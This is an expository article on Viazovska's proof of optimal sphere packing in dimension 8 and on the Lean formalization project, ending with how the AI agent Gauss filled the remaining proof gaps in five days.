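w² P(z + 1) = w² (z + 1)² φ₀(−1/(z + 1)) = (w − 1)² φ₀(−1/(w − 1) − 1),

and since φ₀ has period 1, this is P(w − 1). So the transform turns the integral from −1 to i into the one from 1 to i, and the reverse holds too.

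The path from 0 to i becomes the path from i∞ down to i, and −2P(z) becomes −2φ₀(w). Reversing the direction changes the sign, which gives the last integral in the table. The last integral turns into the integral from 0 to i in the same way. The transform only reorders the four integrals, so â = a.

### The part that changes sign

The −1 half needs no quasimodular forms. Let

ψ = 128 × [(H₃ + H₄)/H₂² + (H₄ − H₂)/H₃²] = 1/q + 144 − 5120q^(1/2) + …

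b(r) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) ∫ ψ(z) e^(πir²z) dz,

again for r > √2 and with z running from 0 to i∞. Expand the sine and move the paths as before. Above i, the three integrals combine into ψ(z + 1) − 2ψ(z) + ψ(z − 1). The series for ψ contains powers of q^(1/2), so ψ has period 2, and ψ(z − 1) is the same as ψ(z + 1).

To simplify the rest, use the table of moves for H₂, H₃ and H₄:

ψ(z + 1) = 128 × [(H₃ + H₄)/H₂² + (H₃ + H₂)/H₄²]

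z² ψ(−1/z) = −128 × [(H₃ + H₂)/H₄² + (H₂ − H₄)/H₃²]

Adding these two lines gives ψ(z), because the terms with H₄² cancel. The combined function above i is therefore −2z² ψ(−1/z), whose expansion begins with 20480q^(1/2), so it decays to zero. So b is also a sum of four integrals that converge at every distance. They follow the same paths as those for a, with e^(πir²z) multiplied by ψ(z + 1), ψ(z − 1), −2ψ(z) and −2z² ψ(−1/z) respectively.

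The Fourier transform exchanges the paths in the same pairs, but now it reverses the sign of every function. On the paths from −1 and 1, the sign changes because z → −1/z swaps H₂ and H₄. The formula for ψ(z + 1) is symmetric in the two, so the substitution only multiplies it by −1/z². On the other two paths, the sign comes from reversing the direction, as it did for a, but this time the functions did not have opposite signs to begin with. Hence b̂ = −b.

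### Putting the parts together

As defined, a and b take purely imaginary values, which Viazovska found convenient for some of her computations. The combination that gives the magic function is

g = (πi/8640) a − (i/240π) b.

Viazovska prints a plus sign between the two terms in both the preprint and the published version, because she drops a minus sign in going from one formula for b to another. With b defined as above, the plus sign would give ĝ instead of g. The formulas she uses afterwards are correct, so the slip does not affect the proof.

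Setting z = it turns the integrals into ordinary ones over positive t:

g(r) = (π/2160) sin²(πr²/2) ∫ A(t) e^(−πr²t) dt for r > √2

ĝ(r) = (π/2160) sin²(πr²/2) ∫ B(t) e^(−πr²t) dt for r > 0

with

A(t) = −t² φ₀(i/t) − (36/π²) ψ(it)

B(t) = −t² φ₀(i/t) + (36/π²) ψ(it).

The two functions differ only in one sign, since the transform keeps a and reverses b.

The constants look arbitrary until you see how A and B behave for large t. The series for φ₋₂, φ₋₄ and ψ give

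A(t) ≈ −(72/π²) e^(2πt) + (8640/π) t − 23328/π²

B(t) ≈ (8640/π) t − 12960/π²

with errors that shrink exponentially. The number 36/π² is the one that makes the e^(2πt) terms cancel in B.

That cancellation gives g and ĝ the right zeros at √2. The sine factor has a double zero there, but g needs a single zero because it has to change sign. The term in e^(2πt) integrates to a multiple of 1/(r² − 2), which is infinite at r = √2 and reduces g's double zero to a single one. This does not happen to ĝ, which keeps its double zero.

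At r = 0, neither function should vanish at all. There sin²(πr²/2) is close to π²r⁴/4, and the term (8640/π)t integrates to 8640/(π³r⁴). The powers of r cancel, and both functions have the value

(π/2160) × (π²/4) × (8640/π³) = 1.

So g(0) = ĝ(0) = 1, as a magic function for E8 requires.

Taking the constant terms into account as well gives the next coefficients. Near the origin,

g(r) = 1 − (23328/8640) r² + … = 1 − (27/10) r² + …

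ĝ(r) = 1 − (12960/8640) r² + … = 1 − (3/2) r² + …

Cohn and Miller had spotted these fractions in their numerical approximations. The coefficient of r⁴ also involves the integral of the leftover part of A or B, which would explain why they found no simple fractions beyond that point.

How could anyone guess φ₀? Cohn remarks that one can write down some necessary conditions, and that the simplest functions satisfying them work. For φ₀ the conditions leave only one candidate. Suppose we look for a function N/Δ, where N has weight 12 and is at most quadratic in E₂. There are not many modular forms to choose from, so N must be

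αE₂²E₄² + βE₂E₄E₆ + γE₄³ + δE₆²

for some constants α, β, γ and δ. If t² φ(i/t) contained a term in t²e^(2πt) or te^(2πt), the integral would be too large near √2 and would destroy the zero there. A term in t² would make the function infinite at the origin. Ruling out these three terms gives three equations:

- α + β + γ + δ = 0
- 2α + β = 0
- 432α − 288β + 720γ − 1008δ = 0

The solution is β = −2α, γ = 0 and δ = α, so N is a multiple of E₂²E₄² − 2E₂E₄E₆ + E₆² = (E₂E₄ − E₆)².

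### Two inequalities

It remains to check the signs. A magic function must satisfy g(r) ≤ 0 for r ≥ √2 and ĝ(r) ≥ 0 everywhere. The factors sin²(πr²/2) and e^(−πr²t) are never negative, so it is enough to prove that

A(t) < 0 and B(t) > 0 for all t > 0.

This reduces a question about functions on 8-dimensional space to one about modular forms on the imaginary axis. The ranges also match, because the integral for g diverges below √2. A negative A therefore does not force g to be negative there, which is consistent with g(0) = 1.

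Lee's version of the inequalities is easier to handle. Replace t with 1/t, multiply by Δ, which is positive on the imaginary axis, and define

F = (E₂E₄ − E₆)² and G = H₂³(2H₂² + 5H₂H₄ + 5H₄²).

Then the condition A(t) < 0 for all t becomes F + (18/π²)G > 0 along the imaginary axis, and the condition B(t) > 0 becomes F < (18/π²)G.

The inequality for A is easy because F and G are both positive on the imaginary axis. An identity of Ramanujan's gives E₂E₄ − E₆ = 720q + 12960q² + …, where every coefficient is positive, and q is positive on the axis, so F is positive. H₂ and H₄ are fourth powers of nonzero real numbers there, so G is positive.

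The inequality for B is the hard one. It compares two functions of different weights, 12 and 10, and involves the constant 18/π², although the coefficients of both series are whole numbers.

### Three proofs

Viazovska proved both inequalities with a computer. She approximated A and B by the first terms of their series. For t ≤ 1 she used an expansion with terms down to e^(−5π/t), and for t ≥ 1 she used another with terms down to e^(−5πt). She bounded the dropped terms using the fact that the nth coefficient of each series involved is at most 2e^(4π√n) in absolute value.

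A computer then checked that each approximation has the right sign and is larger than the greatest possible error. It used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with lower and upper bounds guaranteed to contain it, so rounding cannot invalidate the result. This proof is rigorous, but it would be tedious to check by hand and doesn't explain why the inequalities hold. Cohn wrote in 2016 that no simple proof was known.

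The first proof without computer calculation came seven years later, in Romik's *On Viazovska's modular form inequalities* (2023). Romik splits the hard inequality at t = 1 and uses the exact values of modular forms at the point i, such as E₂(i) = 3/π. For t ≥ 1, he compares e^(3πt)(π²/18)F(it) with e^(3πt)G(it). The series for F begins with q², which is e^(−4πt), and has no negative coefficients, so the first quantity decreases as t grows, from about 13,130 at t = 1. The series for G begins with 20480q^(3/2) and also has no negative coefficients, so the second quantity is always at least 20,480. The inequality therefore holds for t ≥ 1. For t < 1, Romik uses z → −1/z to move to values above 1, then finishes with a similar comparison between a quantity that is at most 288 and one that is at least 468.

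Lee's 2024 proof avoids numerical estimates and explains the constant 18/π² by studying the ratio F(it)/G(it). As t approaches 0, the ratio tends to 18/π², or about 1.82. As t grows, the ratio falls steadily, reaching about 0.98 at t = 1 and approaching 0 after that. It is therefore always below 18/π², which is the inequality we want.

The limit follows from the symmetry z → −1/z, which turns small values of t into large ones, where the series are easy to estimate. The correction to E₂ contributes 36t¹⁰/π² to F(i/t), while G(i/t) is close to 2t¹⁰, and the other terms become negligible. The ratio therefore tends to 18/π².

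To show that the ratio falls, write f′ for the derivative q·df/dq, which multiplies the coefficient of qⁿ by n. Increasing t makes q smaller, so the ratio decreases if

L = F′G − FG′

is positive on the imaginary axis. Lee proves this with the Serre derivative, a modified derivative that suits modular forms:

∂ₖf = f′ − (k/12) E₂ f.

Because Δ′ = E₂Δ, the Serre derivative of f is Δ^(k/12) times the ordinary derivative of f/Δ^(k/12). So if ∂ₖf is positive along the whole axis, f/Δ^(k/12) decreases as t grows. If f is also positive for large t, it is positive for all t.

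This reduces the problem to two facts about L. For large t, F behaves like a multiple of q² and G like a multiple of q^(3/2), so F′/F tends to 2 and G′/G to 3/2. The first is larger, so L is positive there. For the Serre derivative, Lee uses two identities:

∂₁₂∂₁₀F = (5/6) E₄F − 7200 Δ E₂′

∂₁₂∂₁₀G = (5/6) E₄G − 640 Δ H₂

A product rule then gives

∂₂₂L = (∂₁₂∂₁₀F) G − F (∂₁₂∂₁₀G) = Δ × (−7200 E₂′ G + 640 H₂ F).

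The terms with E₄ cancel. Everything that remains is positive because −E₂′ = 24q + 144q² + … is positive, which completes the proof.

The identities reduce to algebra with polynomials in E₂, E₄, E₆, H₂ and H₄, so a person can verify them by hand. Lee also worked on the Lean project, and the blueprint of Sphere Packing in Lean follows this proof. Hariharan and colleagues call it the most notable difference between the argument they set out to formalize and Viazovska's original.

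### From the function to the density

With the inequalities proved, g meets all the conditions for a magic function. Since A is always negative, g's only zeros beyond √2 are those of the sine factor, at √4, √6, √8 and so on. Cohn and Elkies's argument that no other periodic packing is as dense as E8 therefore applies too.

The Cohn–Elkies theorem now limits every packing by balls of E8's standard size to g(0)/ĝ(0) = 1 centre per unit of volume. Each ball has volume π⁴/384, so no packing in 8 dimensions has a density above π⁴/384, which is the density of E8.

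## What had the human project built before Gauss finished the proof?

Before Gauss, the team had written about 20,000 lines of Lean, by Hariharan and colleagues' count. The code defined sphere packings, the E8 lattice and the functions a and b that make up the magic function. It also included much of the theory of modular forms that Viazovska's argument relies on. The largest missing piece was a proof that the Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and reverses the sign of b.

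### From a lecture in Lausanne to a public repository

On 29 November 2023 Buzzard gave a lecture at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Viazovska, a professor there, came to hear about teaching mathematics to a computer. Hariharan, an Imperial College London student spending his third year at EPFL, came to say hello to Buzzard, who had introduced him to Lean. According to the maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project, Buzzard introduced Hariharan to Viazovska at the reception, where the idea of formalizing her proof began.

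They first met to work on it in late February 2024. Over the next three months they set up a repository and wrote some basic Lean code. Viazovska wrote the text of the blueprint, which was Buzzard's suggestion, according to the front page of Sphere Packing in Lean. On 31 May she announced the project at a workshop in Edinburgh.

Three people joined soon afterwards. Christopher Birkbeck, a number theorist at the University of East Anglia, was already writing code about modular forms for Mathlib. Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student at Berkeley, brought his new proof of the two inequalities. Gareth Ma, an undergraduate at Warwick, wrote most of the basic code about packings. In August Hariharan met Bhavik Mehta by chance at EPFL, and Mehta later supervised Hariharan's master's project at Imperial on formalizing the magic function. Ma became less active that autumn, when he moved to Oxford for a master's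 degree. Birkbeck, Hariharan, Lee and Mehta maintained the code. Hariharan and Lee were still students when Gauss finished.

The team kept the repository private for its first year, at first to lay enough groundwork for volunteers to build on, and later so that outside contributions would not affect Hariharan's master's work. They opened it on 13 June 2025, during a workshop at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. Avigad puts the opening in July, but the listing for Viazovska's talk, *Formalizing the sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (2025), and the welcome message that Hariharan (2025) posted in *Announcements* both give the June date.

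When Gauss finished the proof, the human project's code had been public for seven and a half months, and the project had been announced 20 months earlier. The idea was more than two years old, and people sometimes mistakenly say the work had been public for that long.

Volunteers began to contribute after the opening. Hariharan moved to Carnegie Mellon University for his doctorate, and in October 2025 he started weekly meetings there and on Zoom, which the team called "packathons". Hariharan's *Weekly Packathons @ CMU* (2025), a thread on the project's forum, describes one volunteer, Matthew Cushman, who joined on 27 October and planned to reach the topology chapter of a Lean textbook that week before trying a lemma. By January he had a pull request under discussion.

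### What the team wanted

In his master's thesis, *Viazovska's Magic Function in Dimension 8*, Hariharan (2025) described the project as challenging people who formalize mathematics to handle a proof that had won a Fields Medal only a few years earlier. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Cambridge that autumn, he wrote that nobody had formalized work that was both as recent and as acclaimed.

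The team's other aims, to understand the proof better and to write reusable code, affected which proofs they chose. For example, the Cohn–Elkies bound depends on Poisson summation, which Mathlib had for sums over the integers but the project needed for lattices in 8 dimensions. In October Moritz Doll, who had written some of Mathlib's code on rapidly decaying functions, suggested a short proof for which Mathlib already had nearly all the ingredients. Hariharan replied that the team was following a more elementary textbook proof. It required several extra results, but these looked like useful generalizations of what Mathlib had, so it was "an opportunity for a bit of library building".

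They chose Lee's proof of the inequalities partly for the same reason. The proof was easier to formalize than Viazovska's computer calculation, and it gave them a reason to develop the theory of quasimodular forms in Lean. The blueprint also included a theorem about more general modular forms that the packing proof did not need, because it followed naturally from the surrounding work and Birkbeck wanted it in Mathlib eventually.

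### Packings and modular forms

In the summer of 2024 the team formalized the basic facts about packings and built a framework for the Cohn–Elkies bound. Much of this work was choosing definitions, which affects how hard every later proof will be. After Gauss finished, Buzzard asked whether it had needed to make any important definitions of its own. In Hariharan's *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026), Birkbeck answered that, as far as he could tell, people had made all the key ones.

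For modular forms, the team could build on Mathlib, which already contained many of the basic facts about Eisenstein series (the family that includes E₄ and E₆) and theta functions. The team's main additions were E₂, the discriminant Δ and the dimension formula.

The dimension formula gives the number of independent modular forms of each weight. This is the fact that identified the sum over E8 with E₄, and it proves other identities between infinite series in the same way. Take the Serre derivative of E₄, which is

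E₄′ − (1/3) E₂E₄.

It is a modular form of weight 6. The dimension formula shows that every modular form of weight 6 is a multiple of E₆, so we only need to find the multiple. The constant term of E₄′ is 0 and those of E₂ and E₄ are 1, so the Serre derivative has constant term −1/3. Since E₆ has constant term 1, it follows that

E₄′ − (1/3) E₂E₄ = −(1/3) E₆, or E₂E₄ − E₆ = 3E₄′.

Lee's proof uses one of Ramanujan's identities. The team formalized the Serre derivative, Ramanujan's identities, and similar identities for theta functions. They got Jacobi's identity H₃ = H₂ + H₄ as a by-product.

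The dimension formula was harder because the textbook proof integrates around a region of the upper half-plane whose lower edge is an arc of a circle, and Mathlib lacked the tools to integrate along such a path. Birkbeck and the number theorist David Loeffler proved key parts of the formula, and the team had to complete the proof by a non-standard route.

### Why the paths have right angles

The same lack of tools affected how the team defined the magic function. Viazovska's function a is a sum of four integrals, one of which runs from −1 to i and another from 1 to i. On paper, the paths of these two don't matter, by Cauchy's theorem, but in Lean the team had to choose a path for each and write a formula for it.

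Hariharan first tried sloping paths and proved the necessary bound for one of the integrals along them. To show that a has double zeros, the proof has to move the path that rises vertically from −1 so that it rises from i instead. Mathlib had Cauchy's theorem for rectangles, so he replaced the sloping paths with right-angled ones. The path from −1 now goes up to −1 + i and then across to i, and the path from 1 goes up to 1 + i and then across to i. This splits a into six integrals instead of four.

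The step also needs a version of Cauchy's theorem for a rectangle with no top, because the paths go up forever. Hariharan derived it from the ordinary version, by which the integral around a rectangle of height m is zero. The function he was integrating tends to zero high in the half-plane, so the top edge's contribution tends to zero as m grows. In the limit, the integral up the left side equals the integral along the bottom plus the integral up the right side.

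Much work remained. At ItaLean, a Lean event in Bologna in December 2025, Tito Sacchi led an effort to finish the formula for the double zeros. In Monticone's *Projects* (2025), a thread for the event's working groups, Sacchi called the two horizontal pieces "quite painful" to work with. The team's definition of *a* used one set of formulas for these pieces and the formalized Cauchy theorem used another, so he had to add a change of variables to connect them.

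The integrals also needed upper bounds. Lean gives any integral that doesn't converge the value 0, so a larger function can have a smaller integral. For example, e^(−t) is less than 1 for every positive t, but in Lean its integral over all positive t is 1, while the integral of the constant function 1 is 0. Hariharan therefore had to prove that each bounding function has a finite integral before using it, and some of those proofs were still sorries in his thesis. He gave each of the six integrals its own file with nearly the same structure, so that he could adapt the argument for one to the next by changing a few formulas.

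### Two new tactics

All these calculations involve complex numbers, which Lean's automation handled badly. Lean has a standard tactic for arithmetic, `norm_num`, which can prove that 2 + 3 = 5 but fails on

(1 + i)(1 + i·i·i) = 2.

A person sees that i·i·i = −i, so the left side is (1 + i)(1 − i) = 2. Without a suitable tactic, Hariharan had to list the algebraic rules needed for each such step.

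Heather Macbeth, who was running a seminar at Imperial on writing tactics, outlined a new tactic called `norm_numI`, and Hariharan and Yunzhou Xie filled it in. The tactic breaks an expression in complex numbers into its smallest parts, writes each part as a + bi, and combines them using the rules for adding, multiplying and so on. At every stage it also produces a proof that the new form equals the old one. The result is one real expression for a and one for b, which `norm_num` can simplify.

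The team also wrote `tendsto_cont`, a tactic that finds the limit of a continuous expression from the known limits of its parts. For example, E₂, E₄ and E₆ each tend to 1 as z goes up towards i∞. Since (E₂E₄ − E₆)² is continuous in all three, it tends to (1 × 1 − 1)² = 0. Both tactics also work in proofs that have nothing to do with spheres.

### What was missing

In June 2025 Hariharan wrote in his thesis that the formalization was still "fairly far from complete". On 21 January 2026, Hariharan, Lee and Birkbeck gave a talk, *Progress on the Sphere Packing Project* (2026), which covered what they had achieved and the problems that remained. The team's paper and the topics that Hariharan proposed for the January packathons show where the gaps were:

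| Part of the proof | What the team still needed |
|---|---|
| Cohn–Elkies bound | Poisson summation in higher dimensions, and the step from periodic packings to all packings |
| Smoothness and decay of a and b | A way to get from functions of one variable to functions on 8-dimensional space |
| Effect of the Fourier transform on a and b | Cauchy's theorem for a path with quarter-circles |
| Double zeros | Proofs that the integrals converge, and a finished version of Sacchi's formula |
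| Inequalities | The last steps of Lee's proof |

A reader of Viazovska's paper might not notice the step about smoothness and decay. She proves that a and b decay quickly as functions of the distance r. The formal proof needs a and b to be Schwartz functions on 8-dimensional space, meaning that they are smooth and that they and all their derivatives decay faster than any inverse power of the distance. Hariharan called the step from the first claim to the second highly nontrivial.

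Mathlib had a theorem that substituting |x|² for the variable in a one-variable Schwartz function gives a Schwartz function of x, but it did not apply to the functions in the proof because it requires decay in both directions along the line. Those functions behave like e^(−s), where s stands for |x|², and e^(−s) grows without limit as s becomes more negative. This growth should not matter, since |x|² is never negative, and Hariharan planned to prove a version of the theorem restricted to s ≥ 0. By January the team had switched to using |x| instead of |x|², as he explained in Cushman's *Whitney/Borel Lemma Usage* (2026).

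The most serious gap was the effect of the Fourier transform, and the right-angled paths had made it worse. Viazovska's argument substitutes w = −1/z, which should turn the integral from −1 to i into the integral from 1 to i. But this substitution bends straight lines:

- The vertical piece from −1 to −1 + i becomes a quarter-circle from 1 to (1 + i)/2.
- The horizontal piece from −1 + i to i becomes a quarter-circle from (1 + i)/2 to i.

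To finish the argument, you have to show that the integral along these two arcs equals the integral along the right-angled path from 1 through 1 + i to i.

A mathematician would do this in one line, because the function is differentiable everywhere between the two paths. But in general, even defining the region between two paths requires the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that doesn't cross itself has an inside and an outside. Nobody had formalized this theorem in Lean. When Hariharan met Hales in March 2025, Hales first asked how the team planned to manage without it.

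They could manage because they knew exactly which region they needed and could describe it with a few inequalities, but they still had to prove Cauchy's theorem for it. Hariharan considered approximating the arc with smaller and smaller squares, but found it hard even to define such a sequence of paths in Lean. The point 1, where both paths begin, was another complication because it lies on the real line, where modular forms are not defined. The integrand tends to zero there because both paths leave the real line vertically, but this too needs a proof.

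Two days after the repository opened, Buzzard wrote in another forum thread, Massot's *Complex analysis* (2025), that the shape was two sides of a square and a quarter of a circle. Birkbeck replied that Macbeth had explained a method that should work. The team still had no formal proof when Gauss began its final run.

### Other AI systems on the project

By then several AI systems had contributed. Harmonic, whose system Aristotle writes Lean proofs, contacted the team in late October 2025, and many members became early users of Aristotle. This led to several pull requests, most of them from Pietro Monticone, who also helped run the project's website. Math, Inc. contacted the team soon afterwards, and the team began to receive pull requests from an earlier version of Gauss too.

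The extra help gave the maintainers more work. On 5 December, Hariharan thanked the contributors in *PRs* (2025) but asked them to check the open pull requests before running a model on a file, because people had already submitted duplicate work twice. He also had pull requests waiting for his review and would not have time for them for several days.

Meanwhile, the team had planned a challenge to find out how much the AI systems could do by themselves. It was to take place at ItaLean, and the team planned it with the event's organizers, Monticone and Lorenzo Luccioli. They would choose three tasks from the project, one each on modular forms, the magic function and the inequalities, and write out the statements and proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Each system would then have a fixed amount of time to turn them into Lean, using only the project's repository and Mathlib. To keep the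 test fair, the team wanted to run the systems themselves, so companies had to give them direct access. Only one company was interested and able to do so, and the team postponed the challenge.

In a talk at ItaLean, Hariharan and Viazovska openly invited AI companies to get involved. Soon afterwards Cameron Freer, a research scientist at MIT, got in touch. He had written a set of "skills" that help Anthropic's model Claude work in Lean, and within a few weeks he made 36 pull requests. The team had merged 16 of them by the time the maintainers wrote their history of the project. That is a large contribution from one person, but the unmerged requests show that a proof Lean accepts can still be a long way from entering the repository.

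In January 2026 the maintainers tried "vibe proving" themselves, or letting an AI model write most of a formal proof. Birkbeck used Claude with Freer's skills to prove a version of the residue theorem, a basic tool for calculating integrals around closed paths. Hariharan used Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.2 to work on the step from periodic packings to all packings, which he wanted to prove in every dimension. That step was still among the proposed topics for the packathon on 27 January, along with Poisson summation and the convergence of the integrals. Three days later, Hariharan learned that Gauss had finished the whole proof.

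## How did Gauss complete the 8-dimensional proof in five days?

Gauss began with a copy of the team's repository, which already contained the statement of the theorem, the key definitions and a written plan for the proof. Five days later, according to Math, Inc., it had replaced every remaining `sorry` with a proof. The team learned of this only afterwards. Most of what outsiders know about the run comes from the finished code and answers that Auguste Poiroux, one of Gauss's developers, gave on the project's forum.

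### Math, Inc. and its agent

Poiroux helped launch the company in late summer 2025 while he was a doctoral student at EPFL, Viazovska's university, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. Jesse Han is its chief executive, and the mathematician Jared Lichtman was the team's first contact there. In a paper co-written with Poiroux, Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge support for Gauss from expMath, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A philanthropic fund for AI in mathematics supports Poiroux and Viazovska's research on autoformalization at EPFL.

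Gauss is an agent, a system in which a language model works with tools over many steps instead of giving a single answer. It writes Lean code and runs the checker. When a proof fails, Lean reports where it failed and what remained to be proved there, and Gauss uses this information to revise its attempt. Math, Inc. wrote in *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) that Gauss "can work autonomously for hours".

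The checker cannot catch every mistake in this process. Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, gave an example in the forum thread that accompanied the launch:

```lean
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

Lean accepts this. But the statement doesn't specify the type of its numbers, so Lean treats them as natural numbers, for which division rounds down. 1/2 is then 0, and the theorem means that 0 is less than 1, which is true but doesn't help a later proof about the fraction ½. Poiroux replied that errors of this sort had happened a few times.

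That exchange concerned Gauss's first large job, a strong version of the prime number theorem, and most of what the company has disclosed about its methods dates from then. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, explained that people wrote the blueprint, although a language model supplied some of its informal proofs. Gauss worked mainly upwards from the lemmas that depended on nothing else. When it failed to prove a statement, it analyzed why. Sometimes the Lean statement didn't match the intended one, the step was too big, or the blueprint was wrong. A person then corrected the blueprint or split the step into smaller ones. People also checked the critical Lean statements by hand.

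Other participants in the thread tried to work out the rest. One was increasingly sure that Gauss used a tree search, which explores several continuations of a proof and drops the unpromising ones, mainly because the company had mentioned Infinibranch, a publicly available technology for copying running virtual machines. Rute pointed out that Math, Inc. might be running existing models inside a large agent system without training any. Someone else wrote that the work had been very expensive, without giving a figure. Poiroux answered one question about training, saying that the company had not trained Gauss on an earlier human project about the prime number theorem. A listener at the company's talk at MIT that month found it interesting but "very light on technical details".

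Math, Inc. later published *Open Gauss*, a related tool for running several agents on one Lean project. It is built around the skills that Cameron Freer had written for Claude, and it starts the agents, connects them to Lean and tracks their work. This gives an idea of how the company organizes such jobs, but *Open Gauss* is a front end for other people's models and workflows, so we can't tell from it which model or search method produced the 8-dimensional proof.

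### Thirty sorries, then silence

Lichtman and his colleagues had already tried Gauss on the public repository when they first met the team in the autumn of 2025, and Gauss had filled 30 sorries. According to the maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project, these included a version of a contour integral that the team had struggled with for months.

The company submitted some of these results as pull requests and kept others back. It says the early version of Gauss proved facts about modular forms, basic properties of packings, and results about rapidly decaying functions that depend only on distance. Loeffler (2026), in *Formalizing modular forms*, describes the period as a "trickle of small PR's then long silence". The silence lasted more than two months, and the maintainers assumed the company had lost interest.

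Poiroux told Scientific American that the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on Hariharan's project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. It then tested the new version on the 8-dimensional proof, and the complete formalization "totally surprised" the developers. Math, Inc. describes a more deliberate effort in its announcement, writing that it set out to complete the rest of the project after the first results. The two accounts could both be true if the company was trying to finish theproof but didn't expect to succeed.

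At 10 pm on 29 January 2026, Han emailed Hariharan to suggest meeting for coffee in Pittsburgh the next day. Hariharan brought Avigad along. Han asked for help with dimension 24. When Hariharan suggested that they finish dimension 8 first, Han said Gauss had already done so. Viazovska recalls in *Formalizing the sphere packing problem* that she heard the news from Poiroux, who said he had a belated Christmas present for her.

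### What Gauss added

Poiroux identified the exact version of the repository that Gauss started from. To reach a sorry-free proof, Gauss had to close every gap the team had left, from Poisson summation to the inequalities. The company reports that the team had expected the remaining work to take another six months with existing tools.

Hariharan and colleagues give the size of the project at three points:

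| Stage | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Before the run | about 20,000 |
| First sorry-free version | 80,000 |
| After compression and reorganization | 60,000 |

They add that generating the proof was easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. The code problems that made the cut necessary, and those that remained after it, mattered a good deal to the team.

Other sources give different line counts. The company's announcement implies about 70,000 lines for dimension 8, and its peak figure of 500,000 covers both dimensions. Loeffler's slides give 200,000 lines for the 8-dimensional proof, later reduced to 50,000, but 200,000 is the company's total for both dimensions after compression, so he may have mistaken that total for the 8-dimensional count. The figures in the table have the best support, because members of the human team and a developer of Gauss co-wrote the paper that contains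 them.

Part of Gauss's code proves Poisson summation. Viazovska showed her audience a graph of that proof, which had around 80 linked definitions and lemmas in five folders. She said Gauss seemed to have found a certificate for her original computer-assisted proof of the inequalities, meaning data that Lean can use to confirm the calculation. The blueprint had called for Lee's algebraic proof instead. Hariharan and colleagues were still investigating how closely Gauss's code follows the blueprint when they wrote their paper.

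Gauss also proved the theorem about more general modular forms that Birkbeck wanted for Mathlib. The team had already shown that, for each weight, finitely many modular forms generate all the others. Gauss's theorem extends this to functions that satisfy only some of the symmetries, such as H₂². Loeffler outlines a way to deduce it by multiplying the function by its images under the missing symmetries, which gives a product with all the symmetries. For example, z → z + 1 and z → −1/z permute H₂², H₃² and H₄², whose product is 256Δ, an ordinary modular form of weight 12.

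The series of a nonzero modular form of weight k cannot start at a power of q higher than k/12. If the original function's series started at a high enough power, the product's series would start above this limit, so the product and the original function would both have to be zero. If the series of two functions agree up to that power, their difference is therefore zero and the functions are equal. Finitely many coefficients thus determine each function, which is why finitely many functions generate the rest.

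The compression pass deleted this theorem because the packing proof doesn't use it. When Birkbeck mentioned it on the day of the announcement, Poiroux put it back within the hour.

### Moving a path that starts where the function is undefined

The best-known gap was in the proof that the Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and reverses the sign of b. The transform turns one of the team's right-angled paths into two quarter-circles from 1 to i. To complete the argument for a, one has to show that

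(z − 1)² φ₀(−1/(z − 1)) e^(πir²z)

has the same integral along the quarter-circles as along the right-angled path from 1 up to 1 + i and across to i.

Textbook versions of Cauchy's theorem require the function to be differentiable on an open region containing both paths. No such region exists here, because both paths start at 1, and any open region around 1 includes points on and below the real line, where the function is undefined. In Massot's thread on complex analysis, Antoine Chambert-Loir suggested formalizing a known elementary proof of Cauchy's theorem, but Hariharan confirmed that, for this reason, it would not be quite enough.

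Buzzard had a more basic worry in July 2025, when he did a calculation by hand on a train and found that the integral did not seem to converge. The cause was a sign error in both the blueprint and Viazovska's published paper. Both state that high in the half-plane, φ₀(z) is at most a constant times e^(−2πiz). This bound is true but nearly useless, because the size of e^(−2πiz) grows like e^(2πy), where y is the height of z. The intended bound is e^(2πiz), which shrinks like e^(−2πy).

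With the right sign, the integral along the vertical path is harmless. At the point z = 1 + iε, just above 1, −1/(z − 1) equals i/ε. The series for φ₀ begins with 518400q, so the integrand is at most about

518400 ε² e^(−2π/ε).

At ε = 0.1 this is already below 10⁻²³, and it keeps falling as ε shrinks.

The direction from which z approaches 1 matters, though. For z = x + iy, the height of −1/(z − 1) is y/|z − 1|². If z approaches 1 almost along the real line, this height can fall towards zero, where φ₀ can be very large. So a proof that moves one path to the other has to avoid points near 1 that lie too close to the real line.

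Gauss did this with a wedge-shaped set and the Poincaré lemma, according to Hariharan and colleagues. A simple version of the argument uses the wedge of points z = x + iy with y > 0 and |x − 1| ≤ y, which opens upwards from 1. Both paths lie inside this wedge, apart from their starting point. In the wedge, |z − 1|² is at most 2y², so the height of −1/(z − 1) is at least 1/(2y). Therefore φ₀(−1/(z − 1)) shrinks at least as fast as e^(−π/y) as z approaches 1 along any route within the wedge.

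For a complex-differentiable function f on a region without holes, the Poincaré lemma gives an antiderivative, a function F whose derivative is f. The integral of f along a path in the region is then F at the end minus F at the start, so it depends only on the endpoints. A wedge is convenient because it is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside. You can therefore define F(z) by integrating f along the straight line from a fixed point to z, without deciding what is inside a curve, so you don't need the Jordan curve theorem.

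The antiderivative exists on the wedge without its tip, so one more step deals with the point 1:

1. Cut off both paths at a small height ε, so that one starts at 1 + iε and the other at the point of the quarter-circle at the same height.
2. Both shortened paths end at i, so their integrals differ only by the integral along the horizontal segment between the two starting points.
3. As ε shrinks, the length of that segment and the size of the function on it both tend to zero. In the limit, the two original integrals are equal.

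During the July discussion, Mario Carneiro, the co-founder of Mathlib, had proposed cutting the paths off in this way. For b, the function that replaces φ₀ decays half as fast, which is still more than fast enough. Gauss's code has separate proofs for a and b. Both proofs cover only paths of these shapes, and the team would like to extend the argument to a broader class.

It is unclear when Gauss first solved this problem. The maintainers recall that the 30 sorries that the earlier Gauss filled in the autumn included a version of a difficult contour integral, but the joint paper states that the team had no formal proof of the Fourier step before the autoformalization. Both accounts could be true, because the company did not submit everything it had proved. If the contour integral from the autumn was this one, and the new version of Gauss could use the old proof, some of the hardest work was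 done before the five days began. Poiroux's answers on the forum don't settle this.

### What people did during the run

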